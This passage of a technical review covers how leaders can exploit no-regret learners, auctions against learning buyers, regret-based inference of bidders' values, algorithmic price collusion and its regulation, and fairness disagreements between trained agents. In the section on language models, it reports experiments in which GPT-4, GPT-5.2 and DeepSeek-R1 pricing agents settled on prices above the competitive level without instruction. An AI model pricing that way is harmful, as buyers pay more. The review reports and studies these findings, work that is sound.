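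Deng and colleagues proved that no leader can beat the Stackelberg value by a lasting amount per round against such a learner. In the rounds where the learner played Mid, the leader played some mixture of Up and Down. Mid must be a best response to that mixture, since otherwise the learner would have gained by swapping it for another action. The leader could therefore have earned the same average by committing to the mixture, so that average is at most the Stackelberg value. The same argument applies to the rounds with Left and Right, so the bound holds for the whole game.

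In practice, some swap regret remains after any finite number of rounds. Hartline shows that the leader's extra payoff per round is at most a constant $C$ times the learner's swap regret per round, but $C$ depends on the game and can be very large. In one of his examples, the leader gains 1 when the learner makes a choice that lowers its own payoff slightly. If the choice lowers it by 0.01, a swap regret of 0.005 per round lets the leader beat the Stackelberg value by 0.5.

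Avrim Blum and Yishay Mansour showed how to turn any no-regret algorithm into one with no swap regret. Their method runs a separate copy of the algorithm for each action. In each round it picks a copy at random and follows its recommendation, with probabilities set so that the chance of consulting an action's copy equals the chance of playing that action. Each copy's no-regret guarantee then ensures that the learner would not have done better by replacing that copy's action with another. By the bounds in Hartline's review, a learner with ten actions needs about ten times as many rounds to guarantee a given level of swap regret as to guarantee the same level of external regret.

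In some games, having no external regret is enough to protect a learner from lasting exploitation. A learner with only two actions has three possible swaps: replace both with the first, replace both with the second, or exchange them. External regret covers the first two, and the gain from the exchange is the sum of their gains, so any no-regret learner with two actions also has no swap regret. The row player in Conitzer's game therefore can't get more than her Stackelberg value of 2.5 per round from a no-regret opponent in the long run. Leaders also gain nothing lasting in constant-sum games, where the two payoffs always add up to the same number and any gain for the leader is a loss for the learner.

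### Selling to a learning buyer

The idea of steering a mean-based learner comes from auctions. *Selling to a No-Regret Buyer* (Braverman, Mao and colleagues, 2017) considers a seller who offers one item per round to the same buyer. In its example, the item's value to the buyer varies at random, and is 1/4 in half the rounds, 1/2 in a quarter of them and 1 in the rest. A fixed price of 1/4 sells every round, 1/2 sells in half the rounds and 1 sells in a quarter of them, so each earns the seller an average of 1/4 per round, which is the most any fixed price can earn.

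The seller can earn more by giving the item away at first. The buyer may bid 0 and get nothing, or bid 1 and get the item at the seller's price for that round, which is 0 in the first half of the game and 1 in the second. The buyer runs a separate mean-based algorithm for each of the three values.

When the item is worth 1/2, bidding 1 gains the buyer 1/2 per round in the first half of the game and loses 1/2 per round in the second. The total stays above zero until the end, so the buyer keeps bidding. When the item is worth 1/4, the buyer gains 1/4 per round in the first half and then loses 3/4 per round, so the buyer stops two thirds of the way through. When it is worth 1, the buyer never loses by bidding. The seller therefore sells at a price of 1 in every round from the halfway point to the two-thirds point, and in half the rounds after that. Revenue averages 1/3 per round over the whole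 game.

If the buyer has more bids to choose from and the seller times the free and expensive periods carefully, the seller's revenue can get arbitrarily close to 1/2 per round. That is the item's full average value, so the buyer is left with almost nothing. The same auction works for any distribution of the buyer's values. *Selling to Multiple No-Regret Buyers* (Cai, Weinberg and colleagues, 2023) presents an auction that does the same with several mean-based buyers.

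Braverman and colleagues argue that continuing to pay 1 for something worth 1/2 is obviously foolish only to someone who knows the seller's plan. The buyer can't tell whether the high prices are permanent or a temporary anomaly.

The example also shows that having no swap regret doesn't always protect a buyer. For each value, the buyer has only two possible bids, so having no regret means having no swap regret either, yet the seller earns more than the best fixed price would bring. The buyer's mistake shows up only when his bids at different values are compared. When the item was worth 1/2, he would have done better to bid as he did when it was worth 1/4 and stop after two thirds of the game. Braverman and colleagues built an algorithm that also has no regret of this kind, and proved that a seller facing it can't do better in the long run than by charging the best fixed price.

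In Bayesian games, players have private information, such as the buyer's value. In *Strategizing against Learners in Bayesian Games* (2022), the learner's strategy is a plan that gives an action for each piece of private information, so checking one value at a time does not compare whole plans. Hartline notes that both Bayesian games and extensive-form games, in which players make several moves in turn, require stronger conditions than no swap regret.

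The most profitable auction works only if the buyer is willing to bid more than the item is worth to him. Overbidding never helps in the usual advertising auctions, so a sensible program would rule it out. Even against a program that never overbids, the seller can profit by lowering the minimum price over time. Suppose the buyer pays what he bids when he wins, a bid of 1/2 always wins, and a bid of 1/4 wins only after the first third of the game. When the item is worth 1, the buyer keeps bidding 1/2 to the end, because that bid built up a lead in total payoff while 1/4 was still losing. The seller earns 7/24 per round, or about 0.29. For other distributions of values, this method can earn many times as much as the best fixed price while capturing only a small share of the item's full value.

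### When the leader does not know the learner's payoffs

So far, the leader has known the learner's payoffs. Zhang, Ma and Mazumdar (2025), in *Learning to Steer Learners in Games*, found that without this knowledge she may not reach even the Stackelberg value. They constructed two games with the same payoffs for the leader but different payoffs for the learner. Whatever method the leader uses, some no-regret algorithm keeps her below the Stackelberg value by a fixed amount per round in one of the two games. A no-regret learner can make some misleading moves, as long as they don't add up to much regret, and these can stop the leader from finding out which game she is in.

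The learner in this proof uses an algorithm tailored to the leader's method. Ordinary algorithms give more away, and Zhang and colleagues describe two cases in which the leader can work out enough about the payoffs:

- The learner has two actions and always shifts towards the better response to the leader's last move. She can try different mixtures of her own actions and narrow down the point at which the shift changes direction.
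- The learner updates its probabilities by a known formula, stochastic mirror ascent, with a known step size. She plays each of her actions many times and works backwards from how the probabilities change, even if the learner adds random noise.

The leader then commits to a slightly cautious version of the Stackelberg strategy, so that small errors in her estimates don't change the learner's response. The exploration takes up a vanishing share of the rounds as the game gets longer. Zhang and colleagues say that most existing no-regret algorithms resemble one of these two cases, so a learner running a well-known algorithm gains little protection from hiding its payoffs. However, their methods only bring the leader up to the Stackelberg value and do not show how to beat it.

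### How hard it is to plan

Even a leader who knows everything has to find a good sequence of actions. Against a mean-based learner, she only needs to track the total for each of the learner's actions. Deng and colleagues picture these totals as a point in space. Each of her moves pushes the point in some direction, and the region the point is in determines what the learner does next. She has to find the most profitable path. In the game with Left, Mid and Right, a path that changes direction once was enough, but Deng and colleagues did not know how to find the best path in general.

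*Maximizing utility in multi-agent environments by anticipating the behavior of other learners* (Assos, Dagan and Daskalakis, 2024) gave the first evidence that there is no efficient method. However, it considered only a learner that always plays the action with the highest total, which is not a no-regret algorithm, and showed only that it is hard to tell whether the leader can earn $T$ in total or at most $T-1$. *Computational Intractability of Strategizing against Online Learners* (Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman, 2025) removed both limits by proving that it is NP-hard to get within some fixed amount per round of the best possible result against multiplicative weights.

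*The Complexity of Strategizing Against No-Regret Learners* (Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis, 2026) extended this to every deterministic mean-based algorithm whose $\gamma$ shrinks fast enough. The problem stays hard even if the leader can randomise in every round and has to compete only with the best sequence of unrandomised actions.

The proof uses a game built from a network of points, some of them joined by lines. The leader can "activate" a point and then "harvest" it, and she earns something only if she harvests a point while the learner is playing the matching action. Activating a point raises the total for that action, but also the totals for several "alarm" actions, including one for each line that ends at the point. Harvesting lowers the matching action's total but leaves the alarm totals unchanged. If the leader activates two joined points, the total for their line's alarm can exceed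 that of the action she wants, and the learner then plays the alarm, which earns her nothing. To earn a lot, she needs a large set of points with no lines between them. Finding such a set is a classic hard problem, and it is hard even to tell networks with a large set from those in which every such set is less than a hundredth of that size.

The bounds in the proof imply that no efficient method can guarantee the leader even 30% of the best possible reward in these games.

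### Whether this protects learners

These hardness results apply to methods that must work in every game, but a leader usually faces one particular game. Assos, Dagan and Rajaraman list efficient methods for several types of game, including many auctions, contracts between an employer and a worker, and persuasion, in which one side decides what information to show the other. Other methods work if both sides have only two actions or if the learner has a short memory. Learning programs already spend real money in auctions, so the theorem gives advertisers little assurance that an opponent can't steer their bidding.

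The games used in the hardness proofs also get larger as the number of rounds increases. This growth can be slow, but the proofs don't cover games whose number of actions stays small and fixed as the rounds increase. A leader also doesn't need a near-optimal plan to do harm. A seller who follows the simple plan of giving the item away for half the game and then charging the full price earns a third more than the best fixed price would bring.

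In long zero-sum games, the leader gains little from planning ahead. Su and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis show that if she simply best-responds in each round to the learner's current probabilities, her total payoff is within the learner's regret of the best possible.

The evidence that real programs can be steered is stronger than the evidence that anyone steers them. Braverman and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Nekipelov and others, which found that most bidders on the search engine Bing behaved consistently with no-regret learning. However, a no-regret bidder is not necessarily mean-based. As evidence of actual steering, Braverman and colleagues have only anecdotal evidence that minimum prices change over time when an advertiser has no competitors.

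### Choosing an algorithm

A learner can't rely on its opponent's ignorance or lack of computing power, but it can choose an algorithm that is harder to exploit. The best choice depends on the opponent. *Pareto-Optimal Algorithms for Learning in Games* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2024) compares algorithms for a learner that knows its own payoffs but not its opponent's. One algorithm dominates another if the learner does at least as well with it against every possible opponent, and better by a fixed amount per round against at least one. An algorithm is Pareto-optimal if no other algorithm dominates it.

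By this standard, every algorithm with no swap regret is Pareto-optimal, while multiplicative weights is dominated in many games. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove this by treating an algorithm as a menu of every average pattern of joint play that a leader could bring about against it. The leader picks the pattern she likes best. All algorithms with no swap regret have the same menu, and the menu of every no-regret algorithm includes it. A mean-based algorithm usually adds other patterns, such as the one in which the leader plays Up against Left for half the game and Down against Right for the rest.

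Some additions to the menu benefit both sides. Guruganesh and others found contracts under which employer and worker both do better if the worker uses a manipulable algorithm. A learner that eliminates every opportunity for steering would lose these gains. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues therefore suggest starting from the smallest menu and adding items that might help the learner. For menus with finitely many corners, the result is still Pareto-optimal as long as every addition is better for the learner than the worst items already there.

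*Learning to Play Against Unknown Opponents* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and Schneider, 2025) turns this idea into a method for a learner that has a list of possible opponents and knows how likely each one is. The learner computes a pattern of play to offer each type of opponent, and switches to an algorithm with no swap regret if the opponent deviates from the pattern she chose. The learner can find the best no-regret algorithm of this kind in polynomial time. It may do better if it accepts some regret, but the known method for this is efficient only when the game or the list of opponents is small.

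## Learning algorithms that compete in markets

An advertiser's bidding program leaves a record of its bids, but not of what a click is worth to the advertiser. The 2017 workshop's agenda included inferring such values and working out what a group of learners does together. Assuming that each participant has low external regret helps with both problems.

### What bids reveal about values

Economists have usually assumed that bidders are in a Nash equilibrium, which lets an analyst infer a bidder's value from each bid. In *Econometrics for Learning Agents*, Nekipelov, Syrgkanis and Tardos (2015) assumed only that bidders have low regret, because advertisers in a fast-changing auction may still be learning how to bid.

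The analyst knows the auction's rules and everyone's bids. For any alternative bid $b'$, she can calculate how many more clicks an hour the advertiser would have got by bidding $b'$ throughout, $\Delta P(b')$, and how much more they would have cost, $\Delta C(b')$. If a click is worth $v$ and the advertiser's regret is at most $\varepsilon$ per hour, then for every $b'$

$$v\,\Delta P(b') - \Delta C(b') \leq \varepsilon.$$

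Each alternative bid therefore puts a linear constraint on $v$ and $\varepsilon$. The pairs that meet all the constraints are the ones consistent with the data.

Suppose an advertiser who values each click at $v$ dollars kept changing her bid and got an average of 10 clicks an hour for \$14. A constant low bid would have brought 6 clicks for \$6, and a constant high bid 14 clicks for \$18. The low bid would have lost four clicks and saved \$8, so her hourly regret is at least $8 - 4v$. The high bid would have added four clicks for another \$4, so her regret is also at least $4v - 4$. The smallest regret that fits the data is \$2 an hour, at a value of \$1.50 per click. If the analyst allows a regret of up to \$4 an hour, any value from \$1 to \$2 fits.

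Nekipelov and his co-authors chose as their estimate the value that gave the smallest regret as a share of what the best fixed bid would have earned. They applied the method to a week of data from nine Bing advertising accounts that changed their bids often, sometimes several times an hour. Bids averaged about 60% of the estimated values. In each account, about 30% of the ads fitted a regret of almost zero. For the rest, the smallest possible regret was spread fairly evenly up to 40% of what the best fixed bid would have earned. This is weaker support for no-regret learning than Braverman and colleagues' summary of the study suggests. The advertisers' true values are also unknown, so the estimates cannot be checked against them.

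An experimenter can assign values to bidders and then check the estimates against them. *An Experimental Evaluation of Regret-Based Econometrics* (2016) did this with 120 people in an ad auction, estimating each bidder's value as the number from 1 to 60 that gave the least regret. The estimates were rather imprecise, and only slightly better than those of older methods. Nisan and Noti refined the method in *A "Quantal Regret" Method for Structural Econometrics in Repeated Games* (2017). Their version treats every value as possible, but those with lower regret as more likely. They tested it on data from the ad auction and from simple two-player games, and Hartline reports that its predictions beat those of classical models. He also cites a 2021 study of online ad auctions by Noti and Syrgkanis, in which a regret-based method was better than classical ones at predicting how bidders would behave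 if, for example, the supply of advertising space changed.

### Where no-regret learners end up

When no player has any external regret, the record of their play is a coarse correlated equilibrium, in which nobody would gain by always playing one fixed action. If no player has any swap regret either, the record is a correlated equilibrium, which is a stricter condition. If a mediator picked a past round at random and privately advised each player to repeat her action from that round, no player would do better by departing from this advice, even after hearing it. Both conditions describe the record as a whole, so play may still cycle forever from one round to the next.

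The difference affects prices. Suppose two sellers each choose a whole-dollar profit margin from \$1 to \$8. One buyer arrives per round and buys from the cheaper seller, and the sellers split the sale if they tie. In a Nash equilibrium of a single round, neither margin is above \$2, because if the sellers tied at a higher margin, each would gain by undercutting the other by a dollar.

Suppose the sellers always charge the same margin as each other, which is \$2 in a quarter of rounds, \$4 in half and \$8 in the remaining quarter. The margin averages \$4.50, so each seller earns \$2.25 per round. Always charging \$7 would earn a seller only \$1.75, because it would win only when the rival charges \$8. Always charging \$3 would earn exactly \$2.25, and no other fixed margin does better. So neither seller has external regret, and the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. It is not a correlated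 equilibrium, because a seller told to charge \$8 knows the rival will too, and could earn \$7 instead of \$4 by charging \$7. Correlated equilibrium rules out every margin above \$2 in this market.

In *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude*, Nisan and Zerah (2026) proved that specially designed learners with no external regret can also keep prices high in a more realistic market, where the cheaper seller gets more customers but not all of them. But when they ran multiplicative weights and another standard no-regret algorithm in this market, prices fell to the competitive level, which is the Nash equilibrium of a single round.

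Nisan and Zerah proved that prices fall to the competitive level whenever both sellers use domination-avoiding algorithms, which stop using a price that has nearly always done worse than some other price. The highest price always earns less than a somewhat lower one, so both sellers drop it. The next highest is then always worse than some lower price, and so on down to the competitive price. All mean-based algorithms and all algorithms with no swap regret are domination-avoiding.

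### Why some algorithms settle on high prices

The best-known counterexample is a 2020 simulation by Calvano and others, in the same kind of market. Two sellers each used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the sum of immediate and later profits from each price in each situation, which here was the pair of prices from the previous round. Nisan and Zerah report that the sellers usually captured about 70% of the gap between competitive profits and those of a monopolist who owned both firms. If one seller cut its price, the other did too, and both then slowly raised their prices again. A Q-learner can learn that a price cut raises profit at first but leads to a run of poor rounds, and so avoid it. A domination-avoiding learner makes the cut because it judges each price only by its immediate profit.

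Prices can also stay high because an algorithm draws the wrong inference from its data. Suppose two identical algorithms test margins in step. Each earns \$4 when both set a margin of \$8 and \$3.50 when both set \$7, so \$8 looks better in their data, even though either one would have earned \$7 by undercutting alone. Hartline describes experiments in which statistical mistakes led Q-learners to prices above the competitive level, even though they had no memory of past prices and so could not learn to punish a rival. In one such experiment, prices were competitive when the algorithms also learned what their other prices would have earned. *Misspecified Estimate-then-Optimize Leads to Supra-Competitive Prices* (2026) shows that simpler software, which estimates demand and then sets the best price for that estimate, can have the same problem even if the sellers' algorithms are not exactly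 synchronised.

A third route needs neither punishment nor a mistake by the first seller. In the market with margins from \$1 to \$8, suppose the first seller runs a no-regret algorithm, while the second charges a margin of \$4 in a random half of rounds and \$8 in the rest, whatever its rival does. The learner's best margin is \$7, which earns it \$3.50 per round on average, compared with \$3 for undercutting its rival in every round. Once the learner settles on \$7, the second seller, in effect a Stackelberg leader, earns an average of \$2 per round, and buyers pay an average margin of \$5.50.

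In *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats*, Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) proved that prices rise above the competitive level when one seller uses any no-regret algorithm, including those with no swap regret, and the second seller does at least as well as it would by pricing at random. Both sellers then earn a fixed share of monopoly revenue, so neither has a strong reason to change its algorithm. The theorems guarantee only a small share, but the researchers calculated that prices would be at least about 74% of the monopoly level.

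### Fuel stations and language models

The main field evidence comes from a 2024 study of German petrol stations by Assad and others. According to the literature review in *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026), margins in two-station markets rose when both stations adopted pricing software, but not when only one did. If the software had only helped each station judge demand, a station that adopted it alone should have gained too, so the pattern suggests that the programs affected how the stations competed. It does not show whether the programs learned to punish price cuts or made statistical mistakes.

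Shops were never very likely to adopt Q-learning, because it needs long and costly training, whereas language models come already trained. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 set prices against each other for 300 rounds. Each copy was given the last 100 rounds of prices and its own sales and profits, and could leave notes for its next turn. The instructions were to maximise long-run profit, with no mention of cooperating with the rival. The models could communicate only through prices.

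The market ran 21 times with each of two sets of instructions. One repeated that profit was the goal, while the other mentioned that undercutting a competitor usually increases sales volume. Prices ended above the competitive level under both, but the first set led to higher prices and to profits close to a monopolist's. The second led to an average price of 1.69, compared with a production cost of 1, a competitive price of 1.47 and a monopoly price of 1.92. Telling the models to prefer earlier profits to later ones made almost no difference.

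To test whether a model's notes affect its prices, Fish and colleagues went back to points in the runs and replaced the notes with a sentence about avoiding price wars. The model's next price rose by an average of 0.039, or about 5% of the monopoly markup. A sentence about undercutting lowered it by about as much. The notes therefore influence prices, although each replacement also erased the model's other notes, which could account for part of the change. In February 2026, the researchers repeated the experiment with GPT-5.2 and the first set of instructions. The average price was 1.79 and the average profit was 27.2, compared with profits of 22.3 under competition and 33.8 under monopoly.

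Most of these contests were between identical sellers, but real sellers differ. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2026) varied the sellers in a similar market, using the open model DeepSeek-R1. "Patient" models were told to maximise profit over a long period.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| **Two patient models** | 22% |
| **One patient, one short-sighted** | 10% |
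| **One with less data on past prices** | 7% |
| **A patient model and a Q-learner** | 2–8% |
| **A larger and a smaller patient model** | 21% |
| **Three patient models** | 36% |
| **Four patient models** | 11% |
| **Five patient models** | 3% |

Most differences between sellers lowered prices, but a difference in model size did not, because the smaller model followed the larger one. Three sellers charged more than two, but adding more sellers eventually brought prices down. When Fish and colleagues gave two sellers different instructions, the one told about undercutting charged less and earned more. This is another reason why high prices may not last, since a firm would gain by switching to those instructions. Both sellers still charged more than the competitive price.

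### What counts as collusion

In the United States, high prices alone are not illegal, and sellers are liable for collusion only if they communicate. The Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software helps landlords set rents, fits this rule because it alleges that landlords shared confidential information through the software. The rule does not cover two Q-learners that see only each other's prices, because observing prices does not count as communicating.

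Many economists call high prices collusive only if the sellers sustain them by rewarding cooperation and punishing price cuts, and attribute other high prices to a failure to optimise. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues argue that their result undermines this distinction, since the two sellers in their model reach high prices without threats and neither could gain by changing its algorithm. Fish and colleagues define algorithmic collusion more broadly, as any outcome above the competitive level that learning algorithms produce without having been designed to. This definition covers all the harm to buyers, but it also means that honest mistakes count as collusion.

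Hartline defines competition instead of collusion. A seller behaves competitively if its swap regret per round goes to zero. Any seller can meet this standard with a suitable algorithm, whatever its rivals do, and if all sellers meet it, the result is a correlated equilibrium. In the example where two sellers always charge the same margin, each has no external regret but would gain \$1.25 per round by replacing \$8 with \$7 and \$4 with \$3, so both would fail the standard.

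### Auditing regret

In *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (2024), Hartline, Long and Zhang turned this definition into a test that a regulator can run without the algorithm's source code. The regulator collects a seller's prices, its sales and the probability with which its algorithm chose each price, and estimates what other prices would have earned. The seller's cost is private, as some of the Bing advertisers' information was, so the regulator uses the cost within an accepted range that makes regret smallest. The seller passes if its regret is below a target $\bar r$ and fails if it is above $2\bar r$, with a small chance of error $\delta$.

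With $k$ possible prices, a highest price of $\bar p$ and a probability of at least $\underline{\alpha}$ for each price, the number of rounds needed grows in proportion to

$$\left(\frac{k\,\bar p}{\underline{\alpha}\,\bar r}\right)^2 \log\frac{k}{\delta}.$$

Halving the regret the regulator tolerates therefore requires four times as much data. Requiring sellers to try every price was also a burden, since a shop may never want to charge \$3.00 instead of \$2.99. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2025), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined*, removed this requirement by assuming the worst about prices the seller has not tried. The seller passes only if its regret would be low even under that assumption.

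Uncertainty about costs is a more serious weakness. Suppose two sellers both charge \$10 for something that costs them \$2. Each gets half the sales and earns \$4 per round, but could earn \$7 by charging \$9. If the regulator accepts that the cost might be \$9, the same prices look competitive. In simulations by Hartline and colleagues, Q-learners that charged too much passed the audit when the accepted range of costs was too wide. They conclude that regulators may have to investigate what costs are reasonable in each market, which makes the audit less simple than a test based on data alone.

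The audit also cannot distinguish a seller who charges a high price to get a rival to raise its price from one who has no idea what to charge. Hartline accepts this, since neither is competing, but a law against collusion would then punish incompetence. And the audit assumes that today's price affects only today's sales, so a shop that charges little at first to win regular customers could appear to have high regret.

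California and New York passed laws on pricing algorithms in 2025. In *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026) criticise these laws and similar proposals for trying to suppress even implicit communication between algorithms. They prove that in some games, learners with no swap regret inevitably produce patterns of play that a player can earn more by responding to than by playing any fixed action. These patterns are valuable information, so a ban on all such information passing between algorithms would also ban algorithms that compete well. But the proof uses games constructed for the purpose, and the paper also cites pricing games in which common algorithms reach a Nash equilibrium, where no such information is left. It is still unknown how often a ban would stop sellers from competing in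 real markets.

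## Agents that disagree about what is fair

Some agents' behaviour is already fixed when they meet, unlike that of rival pricing algorithms, which keep adjusting to each other for as long as they share a market. For example, a company may train an agent to negotiate in simulation and then send it to deal with an agent that another company trained. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Riché and colleagues, 2021) showed that two such agents can end up with nothing because the companies had different ideas of a fair deal, even though both companies trained their agents to cooperate.

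A deployer is a person or organisation that trains an agent and sends it to act on their behalf. Agents often learn to cooperate by training with a single partner that learns alongside them. After deployment they face a partner from another deployer, which may behave in ways that never appeared in their training data. The assumption that new cases will resemble the training data therefore fails, as it does in strategic classification. In strategic classification the mismatch arises because people change their data in response to a published classifier, but here it results from choices the deployers made separately before their agents met.

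NeurIPS asked in its 2017 workshop text what interactions between learners are desirable. Stastny and colleagues add that several kinds of cooperation may be desirable, and that learners can fail because each pursues a different one. They presented their paper in 2021 at the workshop on strategic behaviour run by Ben-Porat and colleagues, and at one on cooperation between AI systems. The second workshop's page, Cooperative AI (2021), mentions bargaining problems and coordination with unfamiliar partners in its aims.

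### Coordination and bargaining problems

A coordination problem is a game with several Pareto-optimal equilibria, and the players reach one only if they all aim for the same one. Suppose two friends must each choose between a Bach concert and a Stravinsky concert without talking first. Each gets a payoff of 1 if they choose the same concert and 0 if they don't. This is a pure coordination problem because both friends like the two equilibria equally.

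Even this game is harder for two separate agents than for one planner who controls both. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, points out that treating such a game as a single planning problem preserves the best achievable value but loses information about which of several optimal joint actions each agent will select. Still, any convention would solve the problem, such as choosing the composer whose name comes first alphabetically, and neither friend would have a reason to object.

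In a bargaining problem, the players rank the Pareto-optimal equilibria differently. Suppose two friends get 3 and 2 if they both go to Bach, and 2 and 3 if they both go to Stravinsky. This game is symmetric, meaning that if the players can get $a$ and $b$, they can also get $b$ and $a$. If they can both see the same coin toss, they can use it to choose the concert. Each then gets 2.5 on average, and the method favours neither of them.

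A coin toss is no longer an obvious compromise in an asymmetric bargaining problem. The main example in Stastny and colleagues' paper has these payoffs, with the row player's payoff listed first.

| | Bach | Stravinsky |
|---|---|---|
| **Bach** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Stravinsky** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

A coin toss would give the players 3 and 1.5 on average. The row player could object that Bach gives a higher total, and the column player could object that Stravinsky leaves nobody with less than 2.

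### Four welfare functions

A welfare function is a rule that scores an outcome from all the players' payoffs. Let $V_i$ be player $i$'s expected payoff, $d_i$ the payoff if bargaining fails (here 0), and $V_i^{\max}$ the most player $i$ could get. The table shows four well-known welfare functions and the outcome that scores highest under each in the asymmetric game.

| Welfare function | Best outcome | Recommendation | Payoffs |
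|---|---|---|---|
| **Utilitarian** | highest $V_1 + V_2$ | Bach | 4, 1 |
| **Egalitarian** | highest $\min\{V_1-d_1,\, V_2-d_2\}$ | Stravinsky | 2, 2 |
| **Nash** | highest $(V_1-d_1)(V_2-d_2)$ | fair coin | 3, 1.5 |
| **Kalai–Smorodinsky** | smallest gap between $\frac{V_1-d_1}{V_2-d_2}$ and $\frac{V_1^{\max}-d_1}{V_2^{\max}-d_2}$ | fair coin | 3, 1.5 |

The egalitarian and Kalai–Smorodinsky functions consider only Pareto-optimal outcomes.

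To check the recommendations, suppose a coin that both players can see sends them to Bach with probability $p$ and to Stravinsky otherwise. The row player then gets $2+2p$ on average and the column player gets $2-p$. The sum is $4+p$, which is highest when they always go to Bach. The smaller payoff is $2-p$, which is highest when they always go to Stravinsky. The product is $4+2p-2p^2$, which peaks at 4.5 when $p$ is one half, compared with 4 for either concert alone. Kalai–Smorodinsky gives both players the same fraction of their maximum gain. These maximums are 4 and 2, so the row player should get twice as much as the column player, which also happens when $p$ is one half. Each player then gets three quarters of their maximum.

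The last two functions can give different results. If the payoffs for Stravinsky were 2 and 3 instead, the Nash function would use a weighted coin that gives each player 2.5 on average, while Kalai–Smorodinsky would give them about 2.86 and 2.14.

All four functions are impartial, meaning that the score stays the same if the players swap payoffs. Impartiality is enough to rule out some outcomes. Suppose the choice is between payoffs of (15, 10) and (1, 11). An impartial function gives (1, 11) the same score as (11, 1), and (15, 10) is better than (11, 1) for both players, so no reasonable impartial function gives (1, 11) a higher score than (15, 10). This test does not rank (4, 1) against (2, 2), because neither is better for both players even after a swap.

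Other principles do not settle the matter either. Stastny and colleagues compare the functions on three further properties, and none of the four has them all:

- **The units of payoff should not matter.** If the column player's payoffs were recorded in units a third of the size, the two concerts would be worth (4, 3) and (2, 6). The sum would then favour Stravinsky and the minimum would favour Bach, the reverse of what they chose before. The Nash and Kalai–Smorodinsky functions would still choose the fair coin.
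- **Adding a further option should not change the ranking of the existing ones.** The Kalai–Smorodinsky function fails this test. If a third outcome worth (5, 0) became possible, it would still choose between Bach and Stravinsky, but Bach's probability would rise from one half to two thirds.
- **Higher payoffs should not leave anyone worse off.** If the column player's payoff from Stravinsky rose from 2 to 4, the sum would favour Stravinsky, and the row player's payoff would fall from 4 to 2. The Nash function can also fail in this way.

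### Normative disagreement

Deployers can therefore have good reasons to train their agents to follow different welfare functions. Stastny and colleagues call this normative disagreement when the functions are incompatible. If the row player's agent maximises the sum and the column player's agent maximises the minimum, one chooses Bach, the other chooses Stravinsky, and both get 0. Both would have done better if they had shared either norm.

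Agents can also disagree when their deployers are unselfish. If each deployer had chosen the norm that favours the other side, the row player's agent would choose Stravinsky and the column player's agent would choose Bach, and they would still get nothing.

Most research on cooperation between learning agents uses games in which disagreement about fairness can't arise. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, both players get −1 if they cooperate and −2 if they defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 0 and the other gets −3. Defecting gains a player 1 whatever the other does, so the difficulty is resisting the temptation to defect. But players who want to cooperate have only one sensible way to do it, because all four welfare functions choose mutual cooperation, and even taking turns to defect would give each player only −1.5 on average. In the concert game, neither player is tempted to go to a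 different concert from the other, and the only difficulty is choosing which equilibrium to play.

People from different societies have different ideas of a fair split. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to divide a sum of money, and if the other refuses, both get nothing. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, cites a 2005 study by Henrich and others, which reports that average offers usually ranged from 42% to 48% among Western university students, but from 25% to 57% across fifteen small-scale societies. Torges also cites a review which found that most studies saw less cooperation between people from different cultures than within one culture. He considers this weak evidence, because people may simply distrust strangers.

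### Learning with a partner's learning in mind

Stastny and colleagues tested two existing methods for training agents to cooperate. "Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness" (Foerster, Chen and colleagues, 2017) introduced one of them, known as LOLA. An ordinary learner treats its partner's behaviour as fixed and adjusts its own to earn more. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two such learners usually end up defecting. A LOLA agent also takes into account how its behaviour will affect what its partner learns next.

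Let $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ be the parameters of the two agents' policies, and $V_1$ and $V_2$ their expected payoffs. At each update, the first agent does the following:

1. It predicts the partner's next learning step, assuming that the partner is an ordinary learner with step size $\eta$: $\Delta\theta_2 = \eta\,\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2$.
2. It estimates what its own payoff will be after that step: $V_1 + (\Delta\theta_2)^\top \nabla_{\theta_2}V_1$.
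3. It changes its own parameters in the direction that raises this estimate, including the effect of the change on $\Delta\theta_2$.

With step size $\delta$, the first agent's update is

$$\delta\,\nabla_{\theta_1}V_1 \;+\; \delta\eta\,(\nabla_{\theta_2}V_1)^\top\,\nabla_{\theta_1}\nabla_{\theta_2}V_2.$$

The first term is the ordinary update. The second measures how a change in the agent's policy would alter the partner's next step, weighted by how much that step matters to the agent. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a partner's switch from defection to cooperation is worth 2 per round to the agent. If the agent becomes more likely to answer cooperation with cooperation, its partner has more reason to cooperate, and the second term rewards the agent for that change.

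In 50 training runs, pairs of LOLA agents played in line with tit-for-tat 81% of the time, compared with 21% for pairs of ordinary learners. Tit-for-tat means cooperating first and then copying the partner's last move. LOLA agents earned an average of −1.06 per round, close to the −1 of full cooperation, while ordinary learners earned −1.98. When the agents had to estimate the effects of their behaviour from samples of play, the LOLA agents' average fell to −1.17.

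Foerster and colleagues also used the Coin Game, in which a red and a blue agent move around a grid collecting coins. An agent gains 1 point for taking any coin, but if the coin is the other agent's colour, the other agent loses 2 points. Ordinary learners took coins regardless of colour. About 80% of the coins LOLA agents took were their own colour. This fell to about 60% when they had to infer the other agent's policy from its behaviour.

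A LOLA agent tries to steer its partner's learning, as a leader can steer a no-regret learner, but it looks only one step ahead. It also assumes its partner is an ordinary learner, which is wrong when both agents use LOLA. *COLA* (2022) calls this behaviour "arrogant" because each agent expects to shape the other's learning without adapting to being shaped itself.

LOLA does not specify which welfare function an agent should follow. This does no harm in the Prisoner's Dilemma, because there is only one good outcome. In a bargaining problem, two pairs of agents trained in the same way may settle on different outcomes because they started from different random parameters.

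### Cooperating until the partner cheats

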